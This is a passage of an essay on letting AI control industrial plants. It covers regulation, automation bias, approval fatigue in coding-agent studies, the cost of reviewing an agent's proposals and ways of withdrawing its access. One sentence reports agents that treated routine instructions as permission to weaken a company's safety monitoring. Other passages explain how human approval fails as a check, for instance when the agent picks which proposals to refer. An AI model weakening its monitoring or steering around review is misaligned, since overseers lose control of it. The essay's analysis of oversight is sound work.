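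Outside nuclear power, none of these instruments forbids owners from letting an AI control a plant. The EU bans some uses of AI outright, including, from 2 December 2026, systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, but its list of prohibited practices doesn't include control of infrastructure. The law is therefore less strict than Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, who agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems.

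Industry objects that even conditions can lead to deaths if they delay a safer technology. Suppose 100 plants each have a 0.2% yearly chance of a serious accident, and an AI would halve it. Delaying the AI for 16 months, the length of the EU's postponement, would cause about 0.13 extra accidents on average. If the AI would instead double the risk, the same delay would prevent about 0.27. The objection therefore depends on evidence that the AI is safer, which the EU's conditions are largely meant to gather.

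To justify loosening the rules, the European Union mainly cites the cost of compliance and the missing standards, while Montana's legislators mainly cite property rights, free expression and America's competitive position. The European definition also gives industry one good argument for looser rules. An AI bought to detect contaminated water is subject to the full set of duties, while one bought to cut pumping costs may be subject to none, so a water company with a limited budget might choose the second even though the first would do more for safety.

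The opposite objection is that the rules rely on human oversight without specifying what it involves. The allied guidance doesn't specify whether the "human in the loop" has to approve each command or only watch a screen and intervene. For an AI that picks a set point every five minutes, the phrase can hardly mean approving each one. The AI Act requires oversight that fits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee, so a supervisor with forty plants might comply. It also doesn't set a time within which that person must be able to take over.

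A law could require each owner to state how quickly staff must be able to take over a particular process, and to prove in regular drills that they can. Montana's abandoned clauses on shutdown and fallback came fairly close to this. A single time limit for every plant would be a mistake, because a minute's delay may be harmless in a distillation column but far too long on a power grid.

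## What happens to human approval after access is granted

Operators who pass a takeover drill in the AI's first month may fail the same drill five years later. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to watch the computer and take over when something unusual happens. Those takeovers are rare and difficult, and the operators no longer get the daily practice that would prepare them.

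### Why people lose the ability to take over

An experienced operator can bring a heated vessel to a new temperature with a few smooth movements of the oil valve, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge points out that an operator who has only watched an automated system for years may be a beginner again. If the temperature swings after that operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction.

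Taking over also requires knowing what the process has been doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency can't prepare this way. If the liquid in the vessel is heating by one degree a minute, the operator has only 15 minutes between the alarm at 195 °C and the shutdown at 210 °C. For failures that take seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

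Watching is hard too, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a growing fault. If dirt builds up in the vessel's heating jacket, the controller opens the oil valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays at 180 °C until the valve can't open any further.

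Bainbridge thought that when an owner installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The operators at Yokkaichi were in this position when their AI moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. A trial supervised by veterans who had run the valves by hand therefore tests human backup at its best.

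### How often people follow wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on simulated flights. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

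Still, the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. An owner could reasonably want such an aid for routine work. In a plant, though, one missed event may do more harm than five extra correct responses prevent.

Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. When a pilot can't be sure, shutting down a healthy engine may be safer than ignoring a real fire, which weakens this result as evidence of carelessness.

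Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but many experienced people still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

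People who notice a fault may still respond badly to it. Inside Science reported on a simulator study in which 16 pilots were fairly good at spotting failed instruments but much worse at working out what had gone wrong.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to real control rooms. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their earlier analysis of 18 studies. In that analysis, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies used real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no support for the effect, as reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation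 Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

Wickens and colleagues replied that in this test a plant valve failed, but the computer system helping the operators kept working. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Both results may be right, because an AI that works properly can help staff handle a broken valve, as Alhazmi's models did in simulation, and still leave them poorly prepared for when the AI itself is wrong.

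### Approving an agent's actions

The largest recent test of human approval comes from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the AI company's study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent, which asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

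Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining why it would replace routine human approval with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. An operator who sits near the vessel would probably be more careful, but might not stay careful through hundreds of harmless requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of the seven that went too far. For another group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group still allowed 46% of those seven.

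A third group could write rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. People in all three groups felt highly in control. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them wasn't always foolish. But the study suggests that an owner can't rely on supervisors' own accounts to judge how well they are supervising.

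A record of approvals isn't reliable evidence that people trust an AI system or that it performs well. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a paper on how software workers make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. This matters for a plant that plans to widen an AI's access after a successful trial. If operators approve proposals without reading them, the approval rate will be high after six months even if the AI performed badly.

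Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how much they checked the AI's work based on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in it. Some deliberately left evaluation to the AI in one situation and didn't notice in another that they weren't overseeing it. They could keep prompting and approving while checking only whether the final result worked. In a plant, this kind of checking may miss a problem until something fails.

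The form of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. Requests often showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Similarly, an operator learns more from "vessel reaches 188 °C in twenty minutes" than from "set valve 14 to 62%".

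The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. Operators will probably refuse less often if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written reason.

### Sixty proposals an hour

Suppose an agent proposes 60 actions an hour, and each needs approval. The operator has one minute for each, with no time left for alarms or phone calls. After 50 minutes, the operator has seen as many requests as the coding testers had when their refusal rate fell to about 5%.

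Industry guidance on alarms allows far fewer interruptions. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) recommends about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console in normal operation, on the assumption that an operator needs that long to evaluate the problem, act and see the process respond. It rates more than two alarms in ten minutes as poor and more than ten as a flood. Sixty proposals an hour, or ten every ten minutes, is ten times the target and at the threshold for a flood.

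The table uses ten minutes for each proposal that somebody reads properly. This will often be too long, because a proposal can be simpler than an alarm. But an operator who wants to know whether the thermometer has drifted still has to compare instruments and check the recent trend.

| Way of coping | Proposals read each hour | Reviewers needed at once | Proposals that run unread each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
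| Approve everything unread | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Read a random sample | 6 | 1 | 54 |
| Read only the most serious | 6 | 1 | 54 |
| Read everything | 60 | 10 | 0 |

Reading everything would cost more than the AI in the earlier example brings in, which is $4m a year. If each post takes five people to cover every shift, at $200,000 a year each, keeping ten reviewers on duty at once costs $10m a year, and keeping one on duty costs $1m.

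An operator who reviews a random one in ten of the AI's proposals has a 10% chance of seeing any particular bad one. If a harmful sequence takes five steps, the operator has a 41% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵), but any step they read may look harmless on its own. Sampling is better for measuring the AI's error rate than for preventing individual mistakes.

The remaining option is to raise the threshold for review. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)*. In the example, the other 54 actions an hour would then run under closed-loop control, even if the plant's paperwork still describes the AI as subject to human approval. The plant also needs a way to decide which six are serious. If the agent decides, the mistake that makes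 a proposal dangerous can also stop the agent from referring it to the operator. A fixed program could choose by equipment and size of change, but it might miss a series of small changes.

Plant operators have ignored alarms that came less often than these requests for approval. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes explosions at an Australian gas plant that killed two people in 1998. Investigators found that operators there had routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, or two or three times every ten minutes if spread evenly. An agent proposing 60 actions an hour would make 1,440 requests a day.

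Engineers should therefore be careful about counting approval as a layer of protection. If they assume HSE's usual failure rate of one in ten but approval fails 95% of the time, as it did late in the coding sessions, accidents that depend on approval failing will be more than nine times as frequent as they calculated, other things being equal.

### How access widens without a new decision

A supplier can change the arrangement after the owner has approved it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the automated check in March as a preview that customers could choose. The check became generally available in July, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. Users could choose another setting, and large customers' administrators could turn the feature off. According to Anthropic's figures, the check was safer than the approvals it replaced, but Anthropic,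 rather than its customers, had made it the default. A control-system supplier could similarly add an AI feature to an update that a plant installs to fix a security flaw.

Staff also widen access. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about certain kinds of command. More experienced users give the agent more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The article also reports that agents are rare outside software development, so there is much less evidence about how people in other jobs would behave.

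The AI Futures Project describes staff using chatbots against company policy. This can widen an AI's access without a data link. An operator might check every answer at first, but after a few months of good answers might start typing the suggested set points into the control system without checking them. No diagram would show the AI as having write access, and nobody would have included it in the plant's hazard study.

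Plants may also lose the people who could run them without the AI. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022) write that American nuclear plants must reduce operating costs to survive, and that automation, including changes to the main control room, offers a significant opportunity to do so. Plants can save money by not replacing operators who retire. HSE warns in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators who are moved to a central control room can lose their hands-on knowledge of the equipment.

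Switching off the AI becomes much more expensive once nobody can run the plant by hand. While staff still can, a week without the AI costs the plant about $77,000 of the $4m yearly gain. If they can't, the plant stands idle and loses $3.5m, at the earlier figure of $500,000 a day. Suppose a manager suspects a fault that could cost the firm $500m. If staff can run the plant by hand, switching off the AI for a week makes financial sense when the chance of an accident that week is above about 0.015%. If they can't, the chance has to be above 0.7%, about 45 times as high.

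Aviation already relies heavily on automation. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation says "un-automating" aircraft isn't practical if the industry is to meet its goals for airspace capacity, noise and carbon emissions.

An agent can also weaken the supervision it is under. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

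### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that changes like these could add up across society until people permanently lose control of it, even if no AI seizes power and no single step looks like a disaster. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and so does much of the influence that came with it. Unions, for example, lose leverage when an employer can replace strikers with AI.

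Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to rivals that give it up. The review example supports this for the strictest oversight, since reading every proposal costs more than the AI saves. The argument is weaker when people read only the six most serious proposals, which costs $1m a year, or about a ninth of the profit of a plant with $300m in sales and a 3% profit margin. A rival could gain by dropping this review, but a rule that bound both plants would remove the advantage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that firms can use the wealth they gain from AI to lobby against such rules.

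They also predict that people will stop investing in skills before AI can replace those skills. A company that expects AI to run its distillation columns by 2032 may close its operator training scheme in 2027, and a school leaver who expects the same may choose another career. If the AI then performs poorly, the company won't have enough operators. This seems the most plausible part of the argument as applied to industry, because it requires only that people expect AI to succeed.

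*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticizes such scenarios for all assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. The available evidence also suggests that the process has barely begun, since few of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen AI change employment at their firm. That is reassuring about the present but less useful as a forecast, because Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to hide the loss of influence for a while. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping that loss.

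### Taking access back

People do sometimes withdraw automation. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after a second one had crashed. American regulators let it fly again in November 2020, with flight-control software that compared readings from two sensors and had less power to override the pilots.

Documented cases of people taking control back from automation in plants are harder to find. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. International Paper's staff often did much the same. Neither case followed a reported failure, but both show that operators don't always gradually come to accept whatever a computer does. They could switch back because they still had manual controls and knew how to use them.

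Practice can preserve that ability. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular emergencies. The plants with the most successful automation may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

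An owner could tie this practice to a permission that expires. Suppose the AI's write access to the vessel lapses every 90 days unless the staff have run the vessel by hand for a day. The four days a year without the AI would cost about $44,000, roughly 1% of its annual gain. If everybody forgets, the AI goes back to advising, whereas it would stay in control if its permission lasted until somebody revoked it. At a plant where changing over to manual control is risky, the cost would be higher and a simulator might be the better choice.

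*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends pauses that make people think before approving, rotation of the people who supervise, and training to recognise fatigue. People also seem to review better when they have something substantial to judge. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans the coding agent presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests. An operator might do better reviewing one plan for the next four hours against the maintenance schedule than reviewing 240 separate proposals. This would require automatic limits to keep the agent to the plan.

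A system can also withdraw access automatically when the agent reaches a set limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking a person to approve each action. A plant could use a similar rule, but switching back to the ordinary controller would be safer, because an operator who suddenly receives a stream of proposals from a malfunctioning agent is unlikely to review them well.

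Owners could test human approval by occasionally inserting a false proposal, as the coding study did, while making sure that it can't reach the equipment. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling staff about the tests and keeping them rare might reduce that problem. If operators approved most of the false proposals, their approval would be providing very little protection.
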